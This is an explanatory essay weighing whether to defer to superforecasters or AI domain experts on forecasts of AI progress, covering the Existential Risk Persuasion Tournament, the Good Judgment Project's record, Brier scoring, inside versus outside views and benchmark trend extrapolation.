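# Superforecasters or domain experts: whom to trust on the future of AI

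## What superforecasters, domain experts and deference are

Superforecasters are people whose forecasts have proved highly accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within about a year. Domain experts are people with specialist knowledge of the subject being forecast, here artificial intelligence (AI). The two groups have disagreed about AI progress for years, with superforecasters generally expecting less from AI, and later, than domain experts. Ministries drafting rules for AI and students choosing careers have to act on some expectation of what is coming. They usually cannot work one out unaided, so they have to decide whose forecast to defer to.

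In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered questions about catastrophic risks. One question was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) exists. Rose Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the median forecast was 1% among superforecasters and 9% among domain experts. The median, the middle answer when all are ranked, is a common kind of aggregate, which is a single forecast made from many.

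The gap between 1% and 9% matters for decisions. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would save $20 million if AGI arrived by 2030. The expected saving is $1.8 million at 9%, which justifies the cost, but only $200,000 at 1%, which doesn't. A reader can't test either number yet because the deadline is still years off. The forecasters wrote down their reasons, but a reader who turns to forecasters lacks much of the knowledge needed to judge those reasons. The reader can still look at who the forecasters are and how they have done before.

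### Where superforecasters come from

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed about how it was going and where it would lead. He began asking political and economic experts for predictions that would later prove right or wrong, and published the results in 2005. Tim Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the experts did barely better than dart-throwing chimpanzees.

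Superforecasters were first identified in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA paid five university groups to compete at predicting hundreds of world events. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the groups, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers online. Each year the project named its most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them in teams together for the following year. The project won in all four years, according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023). Luck explains little of the ranking. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, compared with the 2% or so who would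 have kept it if chance alone had ranked people.

Talent only partly explains the superforecasters' success. Some volunteers received about an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning, and the best worked in teams that shared news and argued over each other's estimates. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* describes superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created". They built their record with practice and in a good working environment, so one who gives a quick opinion alone on an unfamiliar subject may be less accurate.

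Kokotajlo notes that the questions generally looked more than a month but less than a year ahead, and that IARPA picked ones on which a reasonable answer would fall between 10% and 90%. *Compromising improves forecasting* reprints one from 2011, on whether Joseph Kabila would remain president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo through 31 January 2012. Others concerned naval clashes in the South China Sea or the gap between Spanish and German bond yields. The Bostrom question falls outside both ranges, because it had more than seven years to run when the XPT forecasters answered it and both medians are below 10%. Being able to tell a 30% chance from a 60% chance in next spring's elections is some evidence of being able to tell 1% from 9% for a technology with no precedent, but how much evidence is debatable.

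The word "superforecaster" has also come to be used more loosely. Good Judgment Inc, which grew out of the project, registered it as a US trademark in June 2016, according to Gleanmark's *SUPERFORECASTER Trademark*, and advertises a network of nearly 200 Superforecasters in *Forecasting Services*. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Good Judgment's Warren Hatch objects to treating the word as a synonym for "good at forecasting". The firm considers people for certification only if they have answered at least 100 questions on its public site, and Hatch says that the Pro Forecasters of Metaculus, a rival forecasting platform, do not qualify for the name. Metaculus answered that each of its Pros has at least 176 resolved questions and the median Pro has more than 900. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* uses the word even more loosely, for computer programs.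 The XPT used it in the narrow sense, for people with records from the Good Judgment Project's own tournaments.

A reader who ignores the distinction could take either of two very different numbers as "what superforecasters think". Samotsvety, a team of competitive forecasters outside the Good Judgment system, put AGI by 2030 at 31% in January 2023. Part of the gap between that and 1% comes from the question, since Samotsvety counted AGI as arriving when a system could pass for a highly capable human under hostile questioning, regardless of Bostrom's opinion. Part may come from timing, because the XPT forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

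### Who counts as an AI expert

"Expert" is vaguer again, because no tournament stands behind it. At least five groups go by the name.

Published researchers are the easiest to identify, since authorship defines the group. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a 2016 survey in which 352 leading AI scientists estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school essay. Published researchers know the technology first-hand, but often only one part of it, and a person can publish on computer vision for years without estimating when AI might automate a whole profession.

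AI safety staff work at places such as Redwood Research and METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Many work with the newest models daily. Many also took the job because they already thought powerful AI might come soon, so their agreement on that point is weaker evidence than it looks.

Some people forecast AI full time. The best-known group is the AI Futures Project. According to Longterm Wiki, its co-founders include Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo summarised the Good Judgment evidence in 2019. Lifland also co-leads Samotsvety and has topped a forecasting leaderboard, so some people are both good forecasters and AI experts.

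Company leaders know about unreleased systems and spending plans that nobody outside can see. They also raise money on the expectation of rapid progress.

Mixed panels combine several professions. The Forecasting Research Institute began the largest current one, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* lists LEAP's members as AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. An "expert" median from such a panel therefore partly reflects the opinions of people who study labour markets or legislation.

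A finding about one of these groups is weak evidence about another, because the groups differ in how their members were selected and in their blind spots and incentives. In the XPT, the 9% on the Bostrom question came from only five domain experts, while the median for all the experts who answered, whatever their subject, was 3%. Domain experts' forecasts also differed between the tournament and a later survey. Hadshar reports that five domain experts who answered during the tournament gave a median probability of 25% that world output will, in some year before 2100, exceed its previous peak by more than 15%. In the survey, the median among 23 domain experts was 5%. The superforecasters hardly moved (2.75% and 3%).

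Treating economists, computer scientists, industry professionals and policy experts as one group may do little harm, since the Forecasting Research Institute found only small statistical differences among them within LEAP. But the comparison does not separate out safety staff or full-time AI forecasters, whose forecasts people most often contrast with those of superforecasters.

### Inside and outside views

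Forecasters also differ in method, and the standard vocabulary for these differences comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he describes writing a school textbook about decision-making with colleagues. After about a year, each team member wrote down how long the rest would take, and the guesses clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum specialist, how similar teams had fared. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team finished eight years later.

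The team arrived at its guess of two years by taking the inside view, reasoning from its own plan, chapters and pace. Fox answered Kahneman from the outside view, reasoning from how often similar cases had turned out a given way. The earlier curriculum teams were the reference class, the set of past cases treated as similar to the present one. The 40% failure rate was a base rate, the frequency of an outcome within the reference class. Fox, the domain expert, had known the base rate all along and had still guessed about two years, like everyone else. So expertise and the inside view are separate things, though they usually occur together in debates about AI.

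The reference class is fairly obvious for a textbook, but most of the dispute about AGI is over which one to use. One XPT team wrote that its members with early dates were projecting from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while those with late dates pointed to some 75 years of AI research and its many failed optimistic predictions. Both camps were taking an outside view of sorts but disagreed about which stretch of the past to count. Both sides also used inside views. Some forecasters argued that AGI needs only larger models and more computing power, with no further theoretical breakthrough, while others argued that current methods have basic limits that no amount of computing power will remove.

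Tetlock advises starting from the outside view and then adjusting with the inside view. Kokotajlo reports some support for this. When Good Judgment forecasters tagged their explanations with the principles they had used, only comparison with similar cases had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. However, the evidence comes from geopolitical questions, and Kokotajlo warned in 2019 that it provides no direct evidence about advanced AI.

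### Scoring a forecast

The usual scoring rule for comparing forecasters' records is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

Take a forecaster who gives 80% to each of ten events, of which eight happen. Each of the eight adds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and each of the two misses adds 0.8² = 0.64, so the average is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. That would have been around the middle of the field in the IARPA tournament, by Kokotajlo's reckoning. A forecaster who says 93% and is right 93% of the time scores about 0.065, close to the best superforecasters. (Kokotajlo's own figures are twice as large, because the tournament used an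 older version of the score that counts the "yes" and the "no" separately.)

On the Bostrom question, if Bostrom does not affirm that AGI exists by the deadline, the superforecasters' 1% scores 0.0001 and the domain experts' 9% scores 0.0081, a difference that would be negligible in any average. If he does, both groups score very badly, with 0.98 for the superforecasters and 0.83 for the domain experts.

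The likelihood ratio shows the contrast better. It measures how many times more probable the observed outcome was under one source's forecasts than under another's. A "yes" was nine times more probable under the domain experts' forecast (0.09 / 0.01), while a "no" was only about 1.09 times more probable under the superforecasters' (0.99 / 0.91). When both sources think an event is unlikely, we learn a lot about which of them to trust if it happens, and almost nothing if it doesn't.

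### Grades of deference

Deference means moving one's probability towards another person's because of who holds it, not because of their argument. It makes sense only for someone who doesn't know everything relevant to the question. *Epistemic deference* observes that a person who did would be an expert of sorts.

A reader who defers fully to superforecasters adopts their 1% estimate. At the other extreme, a reader who gives them no weight keeps the same estimate after learning of theirs. That reader can still find some of the superforecasters' reasons convincing, since that is persuasion rather than deference, and can also defer heavily to someone else.

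The middle course is to take the superforecasters as a prior, meaning the probability or weighting one holds before counting the new evidence, and then to update. Suppose a reader initially trusts the superforecasters three times as much as the domain experts. The blended forecast on the Bostrom question is 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 9% = 3%. If Bostrom then affirmed AGI by the deadline, the likelihood ratio of nine would turn odds of 3 to 1 for the superforecasters into 3 to 1 for the domain experts. If he did not, the odds for the superforecasters would rise slightly, to about 3.3 to 1.

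Unlike the Bostrom question, some AI questions have already resolved. Many concern benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. A newer measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

In 2026, two writers on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how far to defer to superforecasters on AI. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project argued that superforecasters' views on AI should be "basically no update", mainly because of their record on AI so far. Noah Birnbaum, a student of philosophy and economics at the University of Chicago, replied that superforecasters should be the prior. Birnbaum agreed that their errors justify moving towards the experts who had been more right, but said someone still had to work out how far to move. Birnbaum also objected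 that a person in Larsen's position uses their own disputed beliefs about AI to decide which forecasters are reliable, which can be called the bootstrapping objection.

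## The case for starting from superforecasters

Someone can take superforecasters as the prior, as Birnbaum does, without thinking them especially good at AI. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. In complex domains, credentials predict accuracy poorly.
2. Accuracy in past tests is the best available evidence of forecasting skill, and superforecasters have an outstanding test record.
3. The course of AI depends on regulation, adoption and economics as well as on technology, and nobody has a tested record on all of these.
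4. An aggregate of fairly independent judges usually beats one confident insider.
5. So a reader who can't assess the arguments should begin with the superforecasters' aggregate and move away from it only as far as the evidence requires.

The argument concludes only that superforecasters' forecasts are the right starting point. Their underestimates of AI progress are a reason to adjust their forecasts, but don't refute that conclusion. Most of the support for the premises comes from politics and medicine, where researchers have had decades to compare experts' predictions with what happened.

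### Credentials and accuracy

Tetlock's study of political and economic experts ran from 1987 to 2003 and became the book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock scored the experts on calibration (whether events they gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time, for example) and discrimination (whether they gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't). Kokotajlo reports that many of the experts did worse than chance and that all of them did worse than simple rules, such as extending the recent trend in each case. Their accuracy fell towards chance for events five years away.

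Other professions have done no better. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as academic success and reoffending. Kahneman and Klein (2009) report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, cite similar results for graduate admissions and parole violations.

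The consultancy Arb Research reread Tetlock's book after publishing a review of the field, Yagudin and colleagues' *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). Arb's reading suggests that specialists have little advantage over equally educated outsiders, while general education and knowledge of the world matter a lot. The main experiment compared people with doctorates forecasting in their own area with people with doctorates forecasting outside it. Tetlock called the second group "dilettantes" and defined the word only in the last appendix. Undergraduates did far worse than either group. People often overstate these findings. Kahneman and Klein, for example, write that the experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts.

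Tetlock found that some experts forecast better than others, and that the difference was related to how they thought. "Hedgehogs" explained everything with one big idea and were confident in their long-term forecasts. "Foxes" drew on many small ideas and doubted their own ability to predict, and they scored higher. A specialist with a single detailed theory of how AI will develop is at some risk of being a hedgehog, but so is a sceptic who dismisses every new technology as hype. Tetlock also thinks hedgehogs are useful, because they build the detailed models that foxes then compare and combine. Someone who defers to superforecasters may therefore still be relying indirectly on specialists' ideas.

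### The tournament record

The IARPA tournament was a much larger test. Thousands of people made over a million forecasts in it, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to take psychological and political knowledge tests, but few were professional analysts. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* mentions a Brooklyn filmmaker, a retired pipe installer and a former ballroom dancer.

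The project's combined forecasts had Brier scores 60% lower than the official control group's in the first year and 78% lower in the second. Doug Lorch, the most accurate superforecaster of the second year, had a Brier score about a quarter of what random guessing would have produced. Skill also persisted among the ordinary volunteers, and across the whole pool, accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with accuracy in the next.

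The most often quoted result is about how far ahead superforecasters can predict events. According to a September 2026 summary in Hindustan Times, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Tetlock makes a more modest claim in his book *Superforecasting*, that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

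Either version is impressive, but the 300-against-60 result measures discrimination. A forecaster who gave 60% to everything that happened and 40% to everything that didn't would discriminate perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Whether 1% is too low for AGI by 2030 is a matter of calibration, so we can infer little about it from this result.

There is better evidence that the skill is general. The researchers sorted the tournament's questions by region, format and duration, and found that largely the same people did well throughout. For each way of sorting, a single underlying factor accounted for much of the variation. A volunteer who was good on Latin America, for example, tended to be good on China. But all the questions were about world affairs, and the best forecasters also scored higher than the others on political knowledge. Knowing the subject helped, and nobody screened superforecasters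 for knowledge of AI.

If tested accuracy earns trust, as the second premise holds, some computer programs now qualify too. Hindustan Times reports that an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, in September 2026, and that an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute in July suggested AI systems had matched superforecasters on an evolving set of questions. The cup's questions, like IARPA's, resolved within months.

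### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts?

For many readers, the case rests on a claim that its usual source doesn't support. The claim is that superforecasters were about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified material, and people usually cite a study by IARPA's Seth Goldstein and colleagues for it. The Washington Post columnist David Ignatius published a version of the claim in November 2013, and the Association for Psychological Science, among others, repeated it. If true, it would come close to showing directly that tested generalists beat experts in the experts' own field.

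Goldstein's team compared two crowds that answered the same 139 questions in 2013 and 2014. The analysts used the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which ran on a classified network. In a prediction market, people trade options that pay out if an event happens, so a price of $0.60 for an option paying $1 implies a 60% chance. This one used points instead of money. Over its lifetime, it drew an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*).

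The Good Judgment volunteers stated their probabilities directly, in what researchers call a prediction poll. An algorithm combined each person's latest forecast, giving more weight to people with good records and suitable test scores, and then pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. On a version of the Brier score, where lower is better, the poll scored 0.15 and the analysts' market 0.23, making the poll's score 34.7% lower.

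Arb Research objected that the gap reflects both the forecasters' skill and the method of combining their forecasts. Compared with the analysts' market, the Good Judgment Project's own prediction market did about as well, and the simple average of its volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. So the algorithm that combined the volunteers' forecasts probably produced a good part of the advantage, and it might have helped the analysts as much if anyone had applied it to their forecasts. The comparison also did not isolate superforecasters. Good Judgment confirmed to Arb Research that the poll drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters.

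Two of the firm's executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, conceded in a published reply that nobody has data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts, but they offered an indirect comparison. In the tournament's fourth year, superforecasters had their own prediction market, which was not significantly more or less accurate than the algorithm. The algorithm had beaten the analysts' market by 34.7% the year before, so a market of superforecasters would probably have beaten it too. That would answer Arb Research's objection, because it compares one market with another. But the comparison combines results from different years and different sets of questions, and a difference that isn't statistically significant may not be zero.

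It is also unclear how far the analysts' market represents expert opinion. Christian Ruhl, who had co-written a white paper on government forecasting, pointed out in response to Arb Research that analysts chose which questions to answer, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been guessing the price of the rouble for fun. But *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (David Mandel, 2019) noted that the analysts who joined were a small, self-selected group who probably liked forecasting and may have been better at it than their colleagues.

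Volunteers without security clearances matched a self-selected group of professionals who had them, and did much better when their forecasts were aggregated with a better method. Results from public health point the same way. Arb Research found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, an unpublished extension of work with health professionals, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%. During the COVID-19 pandemic, practised amateurs on Metaculus appear to have outdone infectious disease modellers on several questions, according to *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* This is decent evidence that practised generalists can keep up with specialists, but it gives little reason to expect a large lead. Arb Research thought that expertise might well help in a field as technical as machine learning.

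### When to trust an expert's intuition

A specialist might answer that years of working with AI give them a sense of where it is going that no outsider can have. Kahneman and Klein's paper is the standard work on when to believe such a claim. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition misleads people, while Klein had spent his studying people whose intuition works, such as commanders of firefighting crews. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

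Kahneman and Klein settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had enough practice and good feedback to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but researchers later identified the signs they were using. A trader with a hunch about a stock fails the first condition, because the price already reflects any public cue. Kahneman and Klein think long-term political forecasting fails it too, because history depends on too many accidents.

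Long-range AI questions look more like the trader's problem than the nurse's. A researcher who feels that AGI is four years away has never seen AGI arrive, so has had no chance to learn which signs come before it. Each four-year forecast takes four years to check, which leaves time for about ten in succession over a career, and the technology may change beyond recognition from one to the next. The researcher's confidence is not a reliable guide either. Kahneman and Klein observe that confidence often reflects how consistent a person's information is, whatever its quality, so people can be very sure of themselves when their evidence is flimsy and repetitive.

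But the two conditions aren't a reason to distrust all AI expertise. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work but not others. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. Someone who trains AI models sees experimental results within days or weeks, so they may have excellent intuitions about what the next model will do. And the conditions apply only to intuition, so a forecast calculated from measured trends should be judged on other grounds.

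Superforecasters are no better placed than specialists to answer questions about the distant future. They got their feedback on events less than a year away, and Kahneman and Klein called long-term political forecasting "simply impossible", which would apply to everyone. Their paper gives readers as much reason to discount a superforecaster's gut feeling about 2040 as a specialist's.

### Questions that no specialism covers

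The beliefs of people who worry about AI show the third premise most clearly. After the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some very concerned about AI and some sceptical. The concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the results in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

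The two groups nearly agreed about the technology. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. Their forecasts of what would follow differed by a factor of 250. A war between major powers by 2030 was among the events that would have changed the concerned group's minds most, partly because governments at war might spend heavily on AI. AI researchers have no special insight into whether such a war will happen, but superforecasters became known for forecasting similar questions.

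How much this helps depends on the question. The IARPA tournament asked questions close to whether a legislature will pass an AI licensing law. The superforecasters' record in politics offers much less on mainly technological questions, such as whether a model will reach a given score on a mathematics benchmark next year. Like everyone else, superforecasters lack a tested record on everything, and can claim only to have been tested on more of the relevant subjects than most AI researchers have.

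### Selection, bubbles and independent judges

Combining forecasts works because individual errors partly cancel. If 20 forecasters are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the expected squared error of their average is a twentieth of a single forecaster's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is about 53% of a single forecaster's, and adding more people cannot bring it below half. In the tournament's second year, Lorch seems to have been the only one of the thousands of volunteers to beat the project's algorithm.

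This is a good reason to prefer a superforecaster median to one eloquent insider's forecast. The median of an expert panel is also an aggregate, so the argument favors superforecasters over the panel only if the experts' errors are more alike than the superforecasters'. Those who make the argument think they are, because of how people come to work on AI.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 computer scientists believe that powerful AI is near and dangerous. If 20 of those 100 go into AI safety, and only 9 of the other 900 do, then 69% of the new field holds the belief before anyone in it has done any research. An outsider who surveyed the field might mistake that majority for a result of its research. People who join AI companies because they expect the technology to transform the world have a similar effect on opinion there. The Good Judgment Project picked superforecasters for their accuracy on other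 subjects, so their opinions about AI played no part in the choice.

Once in a field, specialists read the same papers, go to the same events and hear the same arguments from one another. As one measure of this, 42% of the experts in the XPT had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and concern about AI is common in it. An expert who hears the same argument from ten friends may feel that ten people have confirmed it, even if all ten got it from the same essay.

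The 42% should not carry too much weight. Going to a meetup doesn't show that a person's opinions came from there, and some people presumably went because they had already thought about AI and become worried. Selection can also make superforecasters more sceptical as a group, because those who become convinced that AI is dangerous may leave general forecasting to work on it. Superforecasters are also not independent of one another. Many had the same training, which stresses base rates, and they compare notes on shared forums. A superforecaster whom Kokotajlo interviewed said that these forums now commonly appoint a "red team" to argue against the consensus. That should help, but a red team drawn from the same forum may share its blind spots.

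Superforecasters' ignorance of the arguments, which specialists often blame for the gap, can't explain much of the disagreement among Karger's 22 participants. Each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and in Karger's judgment they largely understood one another by the end, but the two groups hardly moved closer. They also didn't expect events to bring them together soon. Resolving the most informative short-term question the researchers found would have closed only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap by 2030. Karger left open whether, in the XPT, the experts were biased or the superforecasters knew too little.

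## The case for weighting domain experts with inside views

Thomas Larsen thinks superforecasters know too little about AI. Larsen has discussed AI with a few of them, and in the exchange with Noah Birnbaum describes them as smart, reasonable people who don't know much about it. But the argument doesn't depend on those conversations. Larsen lists four reasons to defer to someone, and argues that none of them applies to superforecasters on AI.

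### Four grounds for deference

One reason to give weight to an expert's inside view is a visibly good track record. Larsen thinks the record has to be in the domain at issue, because people who are sound on their own subject often hold crazy views on others. On AI, superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated benchmark scores by wide margins. Larsen adds that the leaders of an open competition to forecast AI in 2025 all seemed to be specialists in AI risk. This is weak evidence, since Larsen relied only on familiar names and didn't know whether any superforecasters had entered. Larsen also doubted that superforecasters would have done better on real-world effects such as revenue, but knew of no systematic forecasts. Some do exist, and superforecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue too, as the writer Benjamin Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone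 underestimated it* (2026).

Another reason to give experts more weight is that some fields select strongly for people with true beliefs. Larsen would believe a mathematician's surprising claim about mathematics without following the proof, because mathematicians can check one another's work and those who succeed tend to be right. The same goes for engineers on how cars work, but much less for philosophers or sociologists, whose claims are harder to verify. Larsen thinks superforecasters are selected far less strictly than mathematicians. Another participant in the exchange made a very rough guess, which nobody has tested, that 30% to 60% of full-time AI safety staff would qualify as superforecasters if they put in the time.

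People can also earn deference by making correct arguments. If someone has often changed your mind with arguments you could check, you can reasonably trust their conclusions when you can't follow every step. The arguments Larsen has heard from superforecasters are mostly outside views, such as that new technologies have rarely threatened extinction, and Larsen thinks they start from the wrong base rate. Larsen advises anyone inclined to defer to superforecasters to meet one and see whether their reasoning is grounded in technical reality. That is good advice for people who work in AI, but it won't help much if you defer because you can't judge the arguments.

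The last reason to defer to someone is that they are honest and much more intelligent than you. Larsen thinks this applies no more to superforecasters than to someone with a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance test. He also admits that the reason is weak, because many of the smartest people a few centuries ago were superstitious.

AI experts don't meet all four either. Nobody can check a forecast of AGI the way they can check a proof, so the field doesn't select strongly for accurate forecasts. AI experts also aren't obviously smarter than superforecasters. The case for giving them more weight therefore has to rest on their record and their arguments.

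### From chess to geopolitics

The participant who made the guess about safety staff also proposed placing questions on a spectrum by how much they favour specialists. Predicting the best move in a chess position is at one end, where a grandmaster will obviously beat a superforecaster, and geopolitics is at the other, where generalists do well. Many tasks that people don't usually think of as forecasting fall in between. Someone deciding whether to fund an organisation, for example, is implicitly predicting what it will do with the money, and most people would expect an experienced grant-maker to predict this better than a superforecaster.

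The participant thinks that the choice between superforecasters and experts should depend more on how domain-specific and complex a question is than on its time horizon, though people often say that superforecasters are better at short-term questions and experts at long-term ones. A chess specialist is better at predicting the best move in a game, even though the answer may become clear within the hour. By the same reasoning, an AI researcher should have the advantage in predicting how much computing power next year's largest training run will use, but not in predicting whether next year's budget will pass.

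Feedback matters as well as domain. A grandmaster has practised on thousands of games with quick feedback, but nobody has had such practice at predicting AI a decade ahead. The chess example therefore shows that specialists win when a question is technical and they have had feedback, but not how they do on technical questions that take years to resolve. The participant was also unsure where long-term AI forecasts belong on the spectrum.

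### How an AI inside view works

Specialists can partly make up for this lack of practice by calculating. Most inside views on AI progress combine estimates of growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency with a curve that converts the two into predicted abilities.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³. The number grows when companies spend more, when chips do more computation per dollar, and when training runs last longer. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) uses data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, to estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold each year.

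Algorithmic efficiency improves when researchers get the same ability from less compute. If a new technique needs a third of the compute to match an older model, efficiency has tripled. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that researchers often multiply this gain by training compute to get "effective compute", the amount of compute the old technique would have needed for the same result. If training compute quadruples and efficiency triples in a year, effective compute grows twelvefold.

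The efficiency figure is harder to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that roughly agree: the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months, or falls by a factor of about three to four a year. But *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds a factor of 16 to 60 a year for 2023 to 2025. It measures how much less compute later models need to match earlier ones, and includes improvements made after the main training run. An expert who chooses between these figures is making a large judgment call.

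The last step is to convert effective compute into something people care about, often a benchmark score. Scores tend to follow an S-curve. They stay near zero while a test is too hard, climb steeply through the middle and flatten near the top, where few questions remain unsolved. Todd admits to not having fully appreciated that, at the bottom of the curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

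On the simplest S-curve, the logistic curve, steady progress multiplies the odds of a right answer (the number of right answers for each wrong one) by the same factor each year. Going from 2% to 4% accuracy multiplies the odds by 2.04, and going from 10% to 20% multiplies them by 2.25, which is nearly the same. Going from 10% to 12% multiplies them by only 1.23.

Suppose the best score on a new benchmark rises from 2% to 4% in a year. Three forecasters could extend the trend as follows:

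| Years after first test | Adding 2 points a year | Doubling every year | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 8% | 16% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 32% | 26% |
| 5 | 12% | 64% | 42% |
| 6 | 14% | impossible | 60% |
| 8 | 18% | impossible | 86% |

A forecaster who adds the same number of percentage points each year looks accurate for two or three years, then is far too low. Doubling the score each year works well while scores are small, but passes 100% in the sixth year. Todd gives the percentage-point mistake as one reason for forecasts of AI progress that were too slow. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, but it reached 94% by September.

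S-curves are easy to misuse, though. On a test of 300 questions, 2% is six right answers and 4% is twelve. If the second year's model had got nine right, the same method would forecast 14% in the fifth year instead of 42%. The method also assumes that effective compute will keep growing at the same rate, which depends on money and chips. A superforecaster could learn about S-curves in an afternoon, so experts' more lasting advantage is knowing which growth rates to use and noticing early when they change.

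### What tournaments teach

In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Nuño Sempere of the forecasting team Samotsvety argues that forecasters may have picked up habits from short-term questions that hurt them on long-term ones. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for the next six months but may be a bad one for the next ten years. Forecasters may not notice that they are following it, because they often can't tell where their intuitions come from. They have also learned to forecast during what Sempere considers a period of comparative technological stagnation.

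Scoring can also reward the habit. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a major catastrophe each year. The first catastrophe takes 50 years on average, and until it happens, a forecaster who says 0% has a better record than one who correctly says 2%. The chance of no catastrophe in the first ten years is 82%. Even over 50 years with one catastrophe, the forecaster who says 2% has only a slightly better average Brier score, 0.0196 compared with 0.0200.

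It is unclear how much this shaped the superforecasters, because IARPA tried to avoid questions with such extreme probabilities. The members of Sempere's own team are excellent short-term forecasters, yet they expect AI to bring rapid change, so the habits, if they exist, don't affect everyone equally.

Forecasters also tend to spend little time on each question. Sempere blames the platforms, because some have rewarded people for answering many questions and most pay little or nothing, so forecasting remains a hobby. A little time may be enough to forecast an election, but a question about AGI requires the forecaster to learn something about chips, algorithms and economics.

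A former Metaculus employee in the Larsen exchange reports asking superforecasters and professional forecasters about AI timelines and risk, and finding that many knew almost none of the arguments for why AI might be transformative and showed no interest in them. A colleague suggested that the forecasters might just disagree. The former employee replied that disagreeing would mean understanding the arguments and having answers to them, and that the conversations hadn't been like that.

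This is one person's recollection, and it seems to conflict with Karger's study, in which well-informed sceptics hardly changed their minds. Both could be right if most forecasters never looked closely and the few who did were unconvinced. In that case, ignorance would explain quick survey answers better than it explains the lasting disagreement.

Sempere also cites the engineer Dan Luu's review of past futurists' predictions, which supports specialists more directly. The relatively accurate futurists understood their subject deeply and tended to learn from their errors. Those who applied one big idea to everything did badly, whether or not the idea was correct. This fits Tetlock's finding about hedgehogs and suggests that readers should look for experts who know the details and publicly check their old forecasts.

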